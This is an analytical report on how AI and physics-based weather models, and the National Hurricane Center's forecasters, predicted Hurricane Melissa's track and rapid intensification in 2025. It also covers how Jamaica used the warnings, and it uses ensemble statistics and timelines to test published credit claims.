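Google's figure of nearly 100% conflicts with the runs that Papin described. Three days before landfall was 17:25 UTC on 25 October, between the two discussions in which Papin put the share of members reaching Category 5 at about 80%. Any member that struck Jamaica at Category 5 would also be in Papin's count, so the share making a Category 5 landfall could not have been higher in the same run. It may well have been lower, since a member could reach Category 5 and then miss the island or weaken before the coast. The official forecast at the time had Melissa weakening slightly before landfall.

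The five-day figure of 80% is harder to check. In the closest discussion with any count, from 21:00 UTC on 23 October, all 50 members produced a major hurricane, but there is no share for Category 5. Papin wrote that plenty of members were stronger than the official peak of 125 knots, so 80% might have been right as the chance of Melissa reaching Category 5 at any time. It is less plausible as the chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica. At least 40 members would have had to hit the island at that strength, but the average track had just shifted across the range of model forecasts, and in forecasts soon afterwards it passed near or west of the island's western end.

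Google may have counted members from a different run, such as one later on 25 October, when the share could already have been rising towards the next day's 48 of 50. It may have counted a broader event, such as a landfall in Jamaica at any strength. It may also have rerun the model after the storm, perhaps using a different version. The 80% in Google's post matches Papin's share, but Google dates it nearly two days earlier.

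Google's post doesn't give the times of the runs or the rule for counting a landfall, so the published accounts cannot resolve the conflict. Counting the ensemble members in the Weather Lab archive for 23 and 25 October could settle it. For now, the forecasters' counts are stronger evidence because they have exact dates. They suggest that three days before landfall, the model gave Melissa about an 80% chance of reaching Category 5 at any time.

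### What does 40 out of 50 mean?

If about 40 of 50 members reach Category 5, the model's estimated probability is 80%. Another 50 members from the same starting point would probably give a slightly different count, because each member involves random draws. If the members are independent draws from the model, the standard error of the share is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

Here p is the share of members and n is the number of members. The share is therefore uncertain by about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from 67% to 89%. The interval is for the share that the model would produce with an unlimited number of members, so the real chance of a Category 5 hurricane could lie outside it.

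For 48 of 50 members, the same method gives a range of 87% to 99%. The rise from 40 to 48 is about two and a half times its standard error, so random draws are unlikely to explain all of it. Even 50 out of 50 does not mean certainty, because all 50 members would still agree in about one run out of 22 if the model's true share were 94%.

Google adopted a 1,000-member ensemble for 2026, which reduces the standard error of an 80% share to 1.3 percentage points. Google DeepMind says the larger ensemble can capture rare but serious possibilities, such as Melissa's rapid intensification.

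Adding members does not correct an error they all share, such as one in their starting snapshots or training data. In its review of Melissa, ECMWF found that large errors in its estimate of the storm's current intensity had affected its short-range forecasts. The DeepMind model starts from ECMWF's snapshots, so all 50 members may have started with those errors. The errors may have mattered less to a model that infers much of a storm's strength from its surroundings, but ECMWF did not test this in its review.

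The jump in the average track on 23 October also suggests that the members moved together. The average of 50 independent forecasts should be about seven times steadier than a single one, because random differences largely cancel out. The average would be very unlikely to swing from one side of the range of models to the other unless a change affected most members. A new estimate of the storm's position or structure could cause such a swing, especially while Melissa's centre kept re-forming.

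If an ensemble's members share a fault, the real odds of an outcome can be quite different from the share of members that predict it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 25% chance that such a fault makes the forecast useless, and that storms in those cases reach Category 5 only 20% of the time. If the 80% forecast is right in all other cases, the real probability is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. A shared fault could equally make the model's odds too low. Running 1,000 members instead of 50 would not fix either error, so a forecast from a model with different starting data and different weaknesses would be a better check.

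## What did the physics models and other AI models show?

Forecasters could compare the DeepMind ensemble with HAFS, the US regional physics model, which had different weaknesses. Almost six days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were 45 knots, both versions of HAFS predicted that it would reach Category 4 or above. The other main models did less well. The US global model GFS predicted a track towards Hispaniola, ECMWF's physics model forecast the storm's strength poorly, and ECMWF's AI model predicted almost no strengthening.

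### How strong did HAFS make the storm, and how early?

NHC's forecasters rarely quoted wind speeds from HAFS, but they often noted whether its forecast was above or below their own. On the afternoon of 22 October, Papin forecast winds of 115 knots five days later. HAFS-A, HAFS-B and HMON, an older regional model, all predicted stronger winds, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025). The regional models predicted that the strengthening would begin 60 to 96 hours later, once the storm had lined up vertically. It began on 25 October, near the early end of that window.

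| Official forecast (UTC) | Hours before landfall | Melissa's wind then | Official peak | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct, 15:00 | 146 | 45 kt | 105 kt | Regional models higher |
| 22 Oct, 21:00 | 140 | 45 kt | 115 kt | HAFS-A, HAFS-B and HMON higher |
| 23 Oct, 21:00 | 116 | 40 kt | 125 kt | Some regional models higher |
| 24 Oct, 21:00 | 92 | 55 kt | 135 kt | Most models lower |
| 25 Oct, 15:00 | 74 | 60 kt | 135 kt | Most models lower |
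| 26 Oct, 03:00 | 62 | 100 kt | 140 kt | Regional models peak before Jamaica |
| 26 Oct, 21:00 | 44 | 125 kt | 140 kt | HAFS-B shows a Category 5 landfall |

Specific HAFS figures from this early come from hobbyists. In the Storm2K weather forum thread *NATL: MELISSA - Models* (2025), one member read a HAFS-B run on 22 October as reaching 173 knots and 884 mb after 126 hours. An experimental version reached 186 knots and 873 mb, which a member called "definitely overcooked". Melissa peaked at 165 knots and 892 mb, so the HAFS-B run was within 10 knots of the peak.

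That is weaker evidence than it looks, because forum members are more likely to post a spectacular run than a dull one, and a model that often predicts extreme hurricanes will sometimes be right. Papin's remarks are a better guide because they cover both versions of HAFS and several rounds of forecasts. They show that HAFS was predicting a very strong hurricane on 22 and 23 October, but not how close its forecasts usually came to 165 knots.

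The regional models gave less support on 24 and 25 October, while the DeepMind model's Category 5 odds were rising. The official peak of 135 knots was at the high end of the available forecasts, as more models took Melissa near or over Jamaica. HAFS was already having trouble with the track on the afternoon of the 23rd. The National Hurricane Center noted that the forecast tracks from both versions had shifted north and east because they re-formed the storm's centre in a new place overnight.

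The physics models still pointed strongly to rapid intensification. According to the National Hurricane Center, DTOPS, an index that turns their forecasts into probabilities, gave a very high chance early on 25 October that Melissa's winds would rise by 55 knots in 48 hours. The winds rose by at least 77 knots in that time.

That night, the regional models predicted that Melissa would peak before reaching Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025) cites this as the reason for keeping the forecast peak at 140 knots. By the evening of the 26th, every regional model except the older HWRF forecast a Category 5 landfall, according to BobHarlem (2025) in the Storm2K thread. An earlier HAFS-A run had shown a brief interruption in the strengthening. An earlier post in the thread attributes this to the run starting with a less compact storm core than HAFS-B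 did.

Kazmit (2025), another member, reported a 195 mph peak in the HAFS-A run that started at 12:00 UTC on 27 October. Melissa peaked at 190 mph exactly a day after that run started.

HAFS could produce such a storm because its 2 km grid is fine enough to simulate the contracting ring of thunderstorms directly, with nine or ten points across an eye the size of Melissa's. But a fine grid does not help much if the forecast track crosses land too early.

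### Why did GFS send Melissa the wrong way?

From the day Melissa formed, GFS forecast a turn to the north-east, and by that night it predicted that the storm would cross Hispaniola at the weekend. Papin traced the error to the storm's depth in the model. The lower and middle parts of Melissa lined up too soon in the GFS forecast, within a day or two, so deep westerly winds steered the storm the wrong way. HWRF forecast the same turn. ECMWF's model and HAFS correctly kept the storm shallow and tilted, and predicted that it would move north-west or north-north-west.

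Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy that put GFS's average track error for Melissa at 500 miles five days ahead, compared with about 115 miles for the official forecast. By the night of 24 October, GFS had come closer, with a forecast track that passed near the eastern end of Jamaica, but the next morning Papin still discounted it as "an eastward outlier since the storm formed".

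The cause of that persistent error is less certain, but a tendency to straighten sheared storms too quickly fits the pattern better than a small error in the starting conditions. On 21 October, most members of GFS's own ensemble, which start from slightly different conditions, kept Melissa in the Caribbean, so a small starting error could have sent the main run the wrong way. But the main run stayed too far east for four days, and random starting errors would not usually push it in the same direction each time.

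NOAA had not diagnosed the problem when Michael Lowry's Local 10 article appeared in early November 2025. Some people suspected gaps in weather data after US government cuts, but Lowry pointed out that missing data should have hurt the other global physics models too.

A bad track forecast also spoils the intensity forecast, because the model puts the storm over the wrong surface and in the wrong winds. GFS forecast that Melissa would cross mountains, but the real storm stayed over warm water.

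A landfall forecast that is off by even a few hours can add to the error in wind speed. The official forecast issued at 15:00 UTC on 25 October put Melissa inland over Jamaica with winds of 115 knots at 12:00 UTC on the 28th. At that hour the real storm was still offshore, at its peak of 165 knots. The forecast's highest wind was 135 knots, so 30 knots of the 50-knot error came from too low a peak. The other 20 came from weakening the storm too soon, mostly because the forecast brought it ashore too early. A model that simulated the eyewall perfectly would make a similar error if it brought the storm ashore half a day early.

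### What went wrong at ECMWF?

ECMWF's forecasts showed an unusually early sign of Melissa. On 13 October, eight days before it formed, they gave a 10–20% chance of a tropical storm in part of the western Caribbean during the week of the 27th, compared with the normal 2–5% for that time of year. Linus Magnusson and Fernando Prates report this in ECMWF's review of the storm and link the signal to the tropical wave that was then just west of Africa.

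Melissa's track was harder to forecast once the storm had formed. In forecasts from 20 to 22 October, the ensembles of both ECMWF's physics model, the IFS, and its AI model, AIFS, had the storm turning north too early. On average, they had it reaching the latitude of southern Jamaica too soon and too far east. The average error shrank as landfall approached, but both ensembles still had the storm turning north too early around the 25th, which showed the eastern part of the island at risk, whereas Melissa struck the south-west. Both ensembles had a wide spread, which gave forecasters fair warning that the track was uncertain.

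Discussions from the National Hurricane Center (NHC) describe ECMWF's models more favourably. On the night of 23 October, NHC listed ECMWF's forecast among those that passed south of Jamaica and turned north near or beyond its western end. On the 25th, it placed AIFS on the southern and western side of the models. NHC and ECMWF were probably describing different things. NHC's comment on AIFS was about the next 12 to 36 hours, while ECMWF measured where the ensemble average finally crossed 18°N. A forecast storm can correctly move west at first and then turn north too soon. An ensemble average can also lie well to one side of the single forecast that NHC was discussing.

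Some members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, showed rapid intensification in forecasts from 23 to 25 October, but none took the storm's pressure below 900 hPa (hectopascals, or millibars). Melissa reached 892 hPa. The model's coarse grid partly explains the difference.

Starting conditions became a serious problem after Melissa had strengthened. ECMWF's estimates of the storm's current pressure were then wrong by around 60 hPa, and new forecasts also predicted its intensity poorly. At Melissa's peak, an error that size would mean a starting pressure of about 952 hPa, close to the 958 hPa that aircraft had measured more than two days earlier, when the winds were only 105 knots.

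This happened even though aircraft were measuring Melissa closely and dropping instruments into it. One instrument recorded a wind of 252 mph, the highest ever measured by its type, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. Magnusson and Prates ask whether the storm was too small for the system that merges observations into the model, and whether that system could use the observations better. ECMWF is working on both the system's use of observations and its resolution.

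### Why did AIFS keep the storm so weak?

ECMWF found that the AIFS ensemble did not capture the strengthening at all. The ordinary single forecast was no better. In an example for Melissa in *AIFS-TC*, it stays within the tropical-storm range, which ends at 63 knots, while the real storm peaked about 100 knots above that limit.

This was a known weakness of AI weather models, although *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, an NHC guide by Cangialosi, lists both AIFS and the DeepMind model as good for track and intensity. Melissa is a clear exception for AIFS.

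Like Google's earlier AI models, AIFS is limited by a coarse grid and by training data in which hurricanes are too weak. Training the single-forecast version to produce one best answer blurs the core further. When the eyewall's exact position is uncertain, the model can reduce its average error by spreading the strong winds over all the likely positions.

ECMWF's AI ensemble also failed, and the blurring from single-answer training does not explain why, because ECMWF trains the ensemble with a form of the CRPS, the same kind of score that Google DeepMind uses. The two AI ensembles also have similar grids. The obvious remaining difference is that the DeepMind model also learned from storm records.

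*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to correct AIFS's intensity forecasts without retraining the model. The system, AIFS-TC, was trained on the errors AIFS made on storms from 2016 to 2024. It uses the forecast weather around a storm and the latest real-time estimate of the storm itself to predict how many knots to add to AIFS's forecast. Decision trees supply 60% of the correction and a neural network supplies 40%. The AI model Claude Fable 5 built the whole system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

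The developers tested it on storms from 2025, which they had held out of the training data. The average wind error fell from 28.9 to 10.8 knots worldwide, and from 71.1 to 20.9 knots in cases of rapid intensification in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. (ECMWF's announcement gives about 23 knots for rapid intensification.) For Melissa, the corrected forecast roughly follows the storm's actual strengthening and later development, but peaks too low, as does every other forecast in the comparison.

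AIFS's forecasts evidently contained much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, but the model could not turn it into a realistic wind speed. The correction also uses the storm's observed strength at the start, so the improvement does not come from the weather grid alone. It relies on AIFS's track too, so if the forecast storm wrongly crossed an island, the correction would use misleading information about the storm's surroundings.

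None of this was available to forecasters during Melissa. By July 2026, ECMWF had tried a prototype on Hurricane Fausto but was not yet using the correction in real time.

### Did combining the models help?

Some of NHC's consensus models take a simple average of other models' forecasts. HCCA, the corrected consensus, gives more weight to models with a better record and adjusts for their usual biases.

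An outlier like GFS can badly skew a simple average. If four models agree and a fifth puts the storm 500 miles away, the fifth shifts the average by 100 miles. On the night of 23 October, HCCA's forecast track passed south of Jamaica and then turned north near or west of the island's western end, similar to the path Melissa eventually followed. The other consensus models' tracks crossed the island. GFS and HAFS were both too far east that night, so they may have shifted the simpler averages east too.

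HCCA was slower than HAFS to predict an extreme storm. According to the National Hurricane Center, HCCA was the closest match on 21 October to the official forecast of 70 knots for midday on the 26th. Melissa's winds were about 120 knots by then. On 22 October, HCCA was close to the official forecast of 115 knots for the 27th, when the storm's winds reached 145 knots. The consensus had risen substantially but was still roughly 30 knots too low.

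Averaging makes this kind of error likely because it flattens peaks that come at different times. HCCA can correct for biases that have appeared before, but few past storms resemble Melissa. From 24 to 26 October, forecasters repeatedly set the official forecast peak at the high end of the guidance.

### Did the physics models miss Melissa?

Google DeepMind said that traditional models "wavered" over Melissa's path and strength. This is a reasonable description of their track forecasts, although the DeepMind model's track was unsteady too, but it is misleading about strength. In the same account, Google DeepMind later credits "physics-based models like HAFS" with supporting the forecast.

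On 22 October, HAFS was arguably ahead of the DeepMind model on both track and intensity. It forecast a Category 4 or stronger hurricane, and its track was the furthest south-west of the models, while the DeepMind average turned north-east towards Hispaniola. The first count of strong DeepMind members in the discussions came a day later, when all 50 reached Category 3. Earlier DeepMind runs may have been just as strong, but the surviving evidence does not show that the AI model was the first to forecast the threat.

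Physics models also supplied much of the reason to expect rapid intensification. On 22 October, a statistical scheme using ECMWF's forecast winds predicted that the shear over Melissa would fall to 10–15 knots after the next day or so. By the afternoon of the 24th, satellite-based estimates of the shear had dropped from 25 to 15 knots in a day. The IFS could therefore forecast the conditions for a major hurricane well, even though it did poorly at simulating one at the right strength.

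No model beat the official intensity forecasts up to four days ahead, according to Reinhart, but The Eyewall's summary of NHC's post-storm report says that a few did at five days. The summary doesn't name them, but they may well have been regional physics models, which predicted a stronger storm on 22 and 23 October than the official forecast, which was too low. In their preview of the season's results, Cangialosi and colleagues credit both improved regional models and AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to predict more aggressive strengthening.

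HAFS's weakness was that its track forecasts did not stay accurate. By the night of 23 October, they had Melissa passing Jamaica on the wrong side. ECMWF's main forecast had a better track, but its model was poorly suited to predicting peak intensity. On the 25th, both HAFS and ECMWF still moved Melissa towards the island too soon. Most models predicted peak winds below 135 knots that day, while most of the DeepMind model's ensemble members reached Category 5.

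## What did the National Hurricane Center forecast, and how much did it rely on the DeepMind model?

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast a Category 4 hurricane near western Jamaica almost five days before Melissa struck, and first forecast Category 5 strength 68 hours before landfall. Its forecasters used the DeepMind model for the track from the first day. They did not cite it for intensity until 23 October, when they were already forecasting a major hurricane based on regional physics models and a consensus.

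### From 70 knots to Category 5

On 21 October, forecasters expected Melissa's strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid", and the National Hurricane Center's first official forecast reached only 70 knots after five days. The next morning Papin raised the five-day wind forecast to 105 knots, and six hours later to 115. The 115-knot forecast included rapid intensification, with winds rising from 70 to 100 knots in the 24 hours from 18:00 UTC on 25 October. Melissa did start to intensify rapidly on the 25th, the day Papin had forecast three days earlier.

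The table shows how the official forecast developed. The last column lists the guidance that forecasters said was closest to their intensity forecast or supported it. HCCA is the corrected consensus described earlier.

| Issued (UTC) | Hours before landfall | Peak wind | Forecast for Jamaica | Guidance cited for intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 15:00 | 170 | 70 kt | Still offshore on day 5 | HCCA |
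| 22 Oct, 21:00 | 140 | 115 kt | Still offshore on day 5 | HCCA |
| 23 Oct, 21:00 | 116 | 125 kt | 125 kt near the western end | DeepMind average |
| 24 Oct, 15:00 | 98 | 130 kt | 130 kt while approaching the west | DeepMind average |
| 24 Oct, 21:00 | 92 | 135 kt | Category 4 | DeepMind average |
| 25 Oct, 15:00 | 74 | 135 kt | Upper-end Category 4 | DeepMind average |
| 25 Oct, 21:00 | 68 | 140 kt | At least Category 4 | DeepMind average, HAFS-A |
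| 26 Oct, 09:00 | 56 | 140 kt | Category 4 | None named |
| 26 Oct, 15:00 | 50 | 140 kt | Upper-end Category 4 | DeepMind average, HAFS |
| 26 Oct, 21:00 | 44 | 140 kt | Category 5 just offshore | HAFS-B, DeepMind members |
| 27 Oct, 03:00 | 38 | 140 kt | Category 5 at the coast | None named |

On 23 October, 116 hours before landfall, Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm. The National Hurricane Center forecast that it would be a 125-knot hurricane just off the western end of Jamaica at 18:00 UTC on the 28th. Melissa came ashore about half an hour before that time, a little further east, with winds 35 knots stronger than forecast. Reinhart describes the forecast less exactly, as one made five days before landfall for a hurricane over western Jamaica.

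The best-known figure comes from the next day's official forecast, which missed Melissa's position four days ahead by only 11 nautical miles. The National Hurricane Center discussion shows that this position was for noon UTC on 28 October, when the storm was still five hours from landfall.

Some of that accuracy was luck. Papin warned in the same discussion that the timing was more uncertain than usual, and a forecast made a day later was worse. It put the centre inland over Jamaica at the same hour, 67 nautical miles from the earlier position. The earlier position was within 11 nautical miles of the real storm, so the later one was at least 56 nautical miles off. NHC's average five-day error of around 100 nautical miles is a better measure of how well it forecast the track.

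The official wind forecasts for landfall day were all too low. Melissa peaked at 165 knots at noon UTC on 28 October. The forecasts for that hour were 115 knots five days ahead, 130 at four days, 115 at three, 135 at two and 140 at one. The three-day forecast was lower than the four-day one because it placed the storm over land, already weakening, by that time.

### Did Jamaica have three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall?

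The NHC forecast issued 68 hours before landfall had Melissa reaching Category 5 at sea, then weakening to 130 knots, which is Category 4, as it neared Jamaica. A day after the first Category 5 forecast, Papin still expected an upper-end Category 4 landfall. Reinhart says that NHC gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, and Cangialosi and colleagues say almost the same in their preview of the season's results, but NHC's discussions support a slightly weaker claim.

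The National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast from 03:00 UTC on 27 October, 38 hours before landfall, is the first in the table with Category 5 winds at the coast. The previous one came close, with winds of 140 knots just offshore a few hours before the expected landfall. So NHC gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would become a Category 5 hurricane, but less than two days' notice that it would probably still be one when it hit Jamaica.

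Forecasters repeatedly wrote that landfall at Category 4 or Category 5 would have much the same effects on Jamaica. Three days before landfall, Papin warned that Melissa could be the strongest hurricane ever to hit the island directly.

### How a forecaster weighs the guidance

Forecasters first estimate a storm's position, wind and structure from aircraft, satellites and radar, then check which models have a storm that resembles it. On 22 October, the DeepMind average turned Melissa north-east, but aircraft data showed a badly tilted storm, which favoured the ECMWF track further west. Papin partly discounted the DeepMind forecast, which turned out to be wrong. Because of the model's record that season, he still put the National Hurricane Center's track just east of ECMWF's, "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid" (GDMI is NHC's code for the DeepMind average).

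NHC forecasters also avoid sudden changes, because people preparing for a hurricane find it hard to plan around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours, even if it is right on average. On the afternoon of 23 October, the DeepMind average jumped from one side of the range of models to the other, but Papin moved the official track only slightly south. Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC's track forecasts in 2025 were steadier from one cycle to the next than most models'.

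This caution can make a forecast worse when the models' new predictions are more accurate. On 22 October, the official forecast for noon UTC on 27 October was 105 knots. HCCA and the regional models predicted a stronger hurricane, and Papin cited "continuity constraints" for staying below them. Melissa's winds were about 145 knots by the forecast time.

Forecasters often placed their predicted track between those of two aids, HCCA and the DeepMind average. Blending them makes sense if their errors differ, because an eastward error in one can offset a westward error in the other. It also limits the effect on the forecast when one of them suddenly shifts.

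### Why Papin waited to forecast Category 5

On the morning of 25 October, about 40 of the 50 DeepMind ensemble members had Melissa reaching Category 5, but Papin kept the official peak at 135 knots. The National Hurricane Center forecasts wind in steps of 5 knots, so this was the highest value below Category 5. Papin was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty", according to the center's discussion.

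The physics and AI models still differed on how soon Melissa would near Jamaica, which mattered because an early brush with the island could have stopped the strengthening well short of Category 5. Many of the DeepMind ensemble members might then have made the same error, since they had similar tracks over the first day or two.

Six hours later, Papin raised the peak to 140 knots. The share of DeepMind members reaching Category 5 was still about four-fifths, so a change in the model's odds does not explain the decision. Several other things had changed:

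- Melissa's estimated wind had risen from 60 to 80 knots, and an eye was becoming clearer on radar.
- The tracks had moved closer together, and even GFS now showed a direct landfall in Jamaica.
- The latest HAFS-A run peaked at Category 5 in 48 hours.

In the National Hurricane Center discussion, Papin described the new intensity forecast as "siding with the higher intensity aids such as GDMI" and HAFS-A. The DeepMind ensemble had shown Category 5 as a serious possibility since the previous afternoon. Papin made Category 5 the official forecast only once the storm was strengthening, a physics model supported that intensity and the track was more certain.

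### How much did the forecast depend on the DeepMind model?

Forecasters relied on the model most clearly for the track. In at least 11 of the first 25 discussions, the forecaster placed the official track between HCCA and the DeepMind average or described it as a blend that included both. Besides Papin, John Cangialosi did this in the National Hurricane Center discussion from the morning of 23 October, and Richard Pasch and Jack Beven did it later in the storm. The four-day forecast with the 11-mile error was also roughly a blend of the two.

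The official forecast of Melissa's peak intensity rose from 70 to 115 knots on 21 and 22 October, when forecasters cited HCCA and the regional models. Forecasters first cited the DeepMind model as a reason for the intensity forecast on the afternoon of 23 October. Papin noted that all 50 members produced a major hurricane and wrote that the official forecast "will follow suit". Over the next day, the forecast peak rose to 125, 130 and 135 knots, and each time Papin described it as in line with the DeepMind average or closest to it.

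On the night of 24 October, Beven kept the National Hurricane Center's forecast peak at 135 knots because of the expected track. The following night, Beven relied on the regional models. Neither night's forecast discussion mentions the DeepMind model, so any agreement between the official forecast and that model does not show that the forecast depended on it.

Accounts written afterwards give the model more of the credit. Local 10 reported that the model gave forecasters "extra confidence" to issue "uncharacteristically aggressive forecasts" before Melissa. The title of Google DeepMind's May 2026 post says the model helped NHC "better predict" the hurricane, though the post also credits HAFS. Both claims are plausible, but NHC did not produce a forecast without the model for comparison, so nobody can say by how many knots or miles the model improved the forecast.

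The hurricane center's discussions suggest that the DeepMind model mattered most on 24 and 25 October, when most other guidance was below the official peak intensity and the DeepMind ensemble was the main support for keeping the forecast that high. Without it, forecasters might well have lowered the peak or waited longer to forecast Category 5. They would almost certainly still have predicted a major hurricane, because they had already done so on 22 October.

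Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science operations officer, is more cautious in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Hogsett says that AI models indicated Melissa's likely track and strength very early and complemented the physics models, which make different kinds of errors. Asked for an example of AI making a forecast much more accurate, Hogsett named Melissa but warned against judging a tool by one success or failure, and said physics models had done better in other cases.

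"Very early" overstates how soon the track forecast was right, since the DeepMind average was still heading for Hispaniola on 22 October. For strength, the phrase fits only one of the AI models, because ECMWF's missed the intensification. But Hogsett's description of AI as a complement matches how forecasters worked. They rarely used the DeepMind model alone, and they made their boldest change when it agreed with HAFS.

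### What did the forecasters add?

According to Reinhart, the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller average errors up to 96 hours ahead than any of the guidance, including the DeepMind average, which the official forecast often resembled. For track, the DeepMind average was the best individual model, and it was as accurate as the official forecast or slightly more accurate.

One storm is not enough to show whether the forecasters scored well on intensity because of good judgement or because of a bias toward high forecasts that happened to suit it. Melissa became stronger than nearly every forecast, so any forecaster who stayed at the high end of the guidance would have scored well. If the storm had drifted into Jamaica on 26 October, the same forecast would have looked like a serious overestimate. The forecasters did have physical reasons for staying at the high end, such as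 falling wind shear, deep warm water and a centre that was lining up vertically.

Results from the rest of the 2025 season make luck a less likely explanation. Cangialosi and colleagues compared NHC and the models on storms that intensified rapidly, using the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a correctly predicted episode. Suppose a forecaster predicts 12 of 20 episodes, misses the other 8 and raises 4 false alarms. The index is 12/(12 + 8 + 4), or 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would score 1. Predicting rapid intensification for every storm would lower the index by producing many false alarms. NHC had a higher index than all the real-time models in the comparison and detected a larger share of the episodes.

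The DeepMind ensemble's average scored about the same as the older regional model HWRF. That score probably understates how useful the full ensemble was, because averaging smooths out sudden rises in wind speed. Forecasters could also see the individual members, and Papin's discussions more often cite the number of members reaching Category 4 or 5 than the average wind.

In 2025, the DeepMind average was slightly more accurate than the official forecast on Atlantic tracks from 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to NHC's verification report by Cangialosi and colleagues. This is an exception to Hogsett's statement that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model over many storms. Forecasters in October could not know how the model would do on Melissa, though, and blending it with HCCA gave them some useful protection against days like 22 October, even if it did not lower the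 average error.

### Did the strengthening stun forecasters?

Forecasters largely anticipated Melissa's rapid intensification, contrary to the claim that it stunned them. On 21 October they expected slow strengthening, but the official forecast included rapid intensification from the afternoon of the 22nd. Early on the morning of the 23rd, more than two days before the rapid intensification began, Cangialosi wrote that it "appears likely this weekend".

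The National Hurricane Center underestimated how quickly and how much Melissa would strengthen. On the morning of 25 October, its official forecast predicted winds of 100 knots a day later, but they reached about 120. In the center's discussion of 26 October, Robbie Berg called the intensification "extreme".

Forecasters also expected the wind to level off or drop before landfall, but it did not. Eight hours before Melissa came ashore, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 28* (2025) estimated its wind at 150 knots, reported radar signs of a second eyewall, and forecast 145 knots for that afternoon. The post-storm review puts the wind at 165 knots three hours after that discussion. *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 30* (2025) estimated the landfall wind at 160 knots, which the review left unchanged.

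### What was the "first"?

According to Cangialosi and colleagues, Melissa was the first Category 1 hurricane that NHC had forecast to reach Category 5. Papin made that forecast at 21:00 UTC on 25 October, when Melissa's wind was 80 knots, and predicted a peak of 140 knots.

The record is for how weak Melissa was when the National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast it to reach Category 5. The NHC had forecast other storms to reach that category before, and Melissa was no longer a tropical storm when the forecast was made. That morning, when it was still a tropical storm with winds of 60 knots, the official forecast had it peaking at 135 knots, just below Category 5. Papin had called Category 5 "a distinct possibility" the previous afternoon, when the winds were 55 knots, but the NHC did not include it in the official forecast. Most members of the DeepMind ensemble did reach Category 5 from tropical-storm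 strength, but the ensemble was not an official forecast.

*NOAA chief plugs AI in forecasting as hurricane season wraps* (Cusick, 2025) reports that Neil Jacobs, the head of NHC's parent agency NOAA, credited AI technologies used for the first time in 2025 with helping to produce timely and precise forecasts. Hogsett points out that NHC had used other forms of AI for many years. In 2025 it began using AI weather models as guidance for real-time forecasts. Melissa came near the end of that season, so forecasters had several months of results from earlier storms when they decided how far to trust the DeepMind model.

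### How does Melissa compare with Otis?

In contrast, forecasts missed the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Otis in October 2023. Otis grew from a tropical storm into a Category 5 hurricane in about a day and struck Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast. The city had very little time to prepare for a storm of that strength. Cangialosi and colleagues compare NHC's forecasts for Melissa with those for Otis and the two Category 5 landfalls before it, Michael in 2018 and Dorian in 2019. They find that the Melissa forecasts came closest to the storm's strength at landfall, and present this as evidence of a decade's progress in forecasting rapid intensification.

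Forecasters also had more time with Melissa than with Otis. Melissa's rapid intensification began three days before landfall, while Otis did most of its strengthening in its last day at sea. When NHC first forecast Category 5 for Melissa, the storm was already intensifying rapidly and aircraft had been measuring it for days. It is fairer to compare the forecasts made before each storm's rapid intensification began. Melissa's was still far better, because NHC predicted the day it would begin about three days ahead.

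That improvement is not due solely to the DeepMind model, which forecasters did not have in 2023. The US regional models have also improved since then, and Papin cited those models and HCCA when first forecasting Melissa's rapid intensification.

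## How was the warning used in Jamaica?

Jamaica had a hurricane warning in force 88 hours before Melissa came ashore, while it was still a tropical storm. The government opened emergency centres and shelters the next day, and on 26 October it ordered seven communities to evacuate. Most people stayed at home or moved very late. On the morning of the landfall, only about 6,000 of the country's 2.8 million people were in public shelters. The evacuation order covered none of the western parishes that Melissa was about to hit. (Jamaica has 14 parishes, its main units of local government.)

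### From Miami to Kingston

NHC forecasts the storm, and Jamaica's Meteorological Service warns the public. The Office of Disaster Preparedness and Emergency Management (ODPEM) advises on what to do, and the government bases its emergency orders on both. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) describes these roles and reproduces several of the Meteorological Service's 58 bulletins on the storm.

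Forecasts passed quickly from the National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami to Kingston. The Jamaican bulletins give Melissa's position at 7 p.m. on 24 October and at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 27 October, Jamaican time. *Hurricane MELISSA Advisory Archive (Text)* (2025) lists NHC advisories at those same hours. The Jamaican bulletins followed about an hour later.

The bulletin of 8 p.m. on 24 October announced the hurricane warning, meaning that hurricane conditions were expected. Its headline also included the forecast that Melissa would intensify rapidly. Melissa became a hurricane 17 hours later.

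Where the exact hour of a step is unclear, the table gives a range.

| Jamaican time | Hours before landfall | Melissa at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 10 a.m. | 170 | Tropical storm | Caribbean disaster agency activates its regional plan |
| 23 Oct | 108–132 | Tropical storm | Hurricane watch; public hospitals take only emergencies |
| 24 Oct, 8 p.m. | 88 | Tropical storm | Hurricane warning; government declares the island a threatened area the same day |
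| 25 Oct | 60–84 | Tropical storm, then hurricane | National emergency centre fully active; shelters activated |
| 26 Oct | 36–56 | Category 4 | Evacuation order; both international airports closed |
| 27 Oct, morning | 24–36 | Category 5 | 972 people in 76 shelters |
| 27 Oct, evening | 12–19 | Category 5 | 133 shelters in use |
| 28 Oct, morning | Under 12 | Category 5 | About 6,000 people in 382 shelters |
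| 28 Oct, evening | After landfall | Moving away | Almost 15,000 people in shelters |
| 29 Oct | After landfall | Moving away | Over 25,000 people in shelters |

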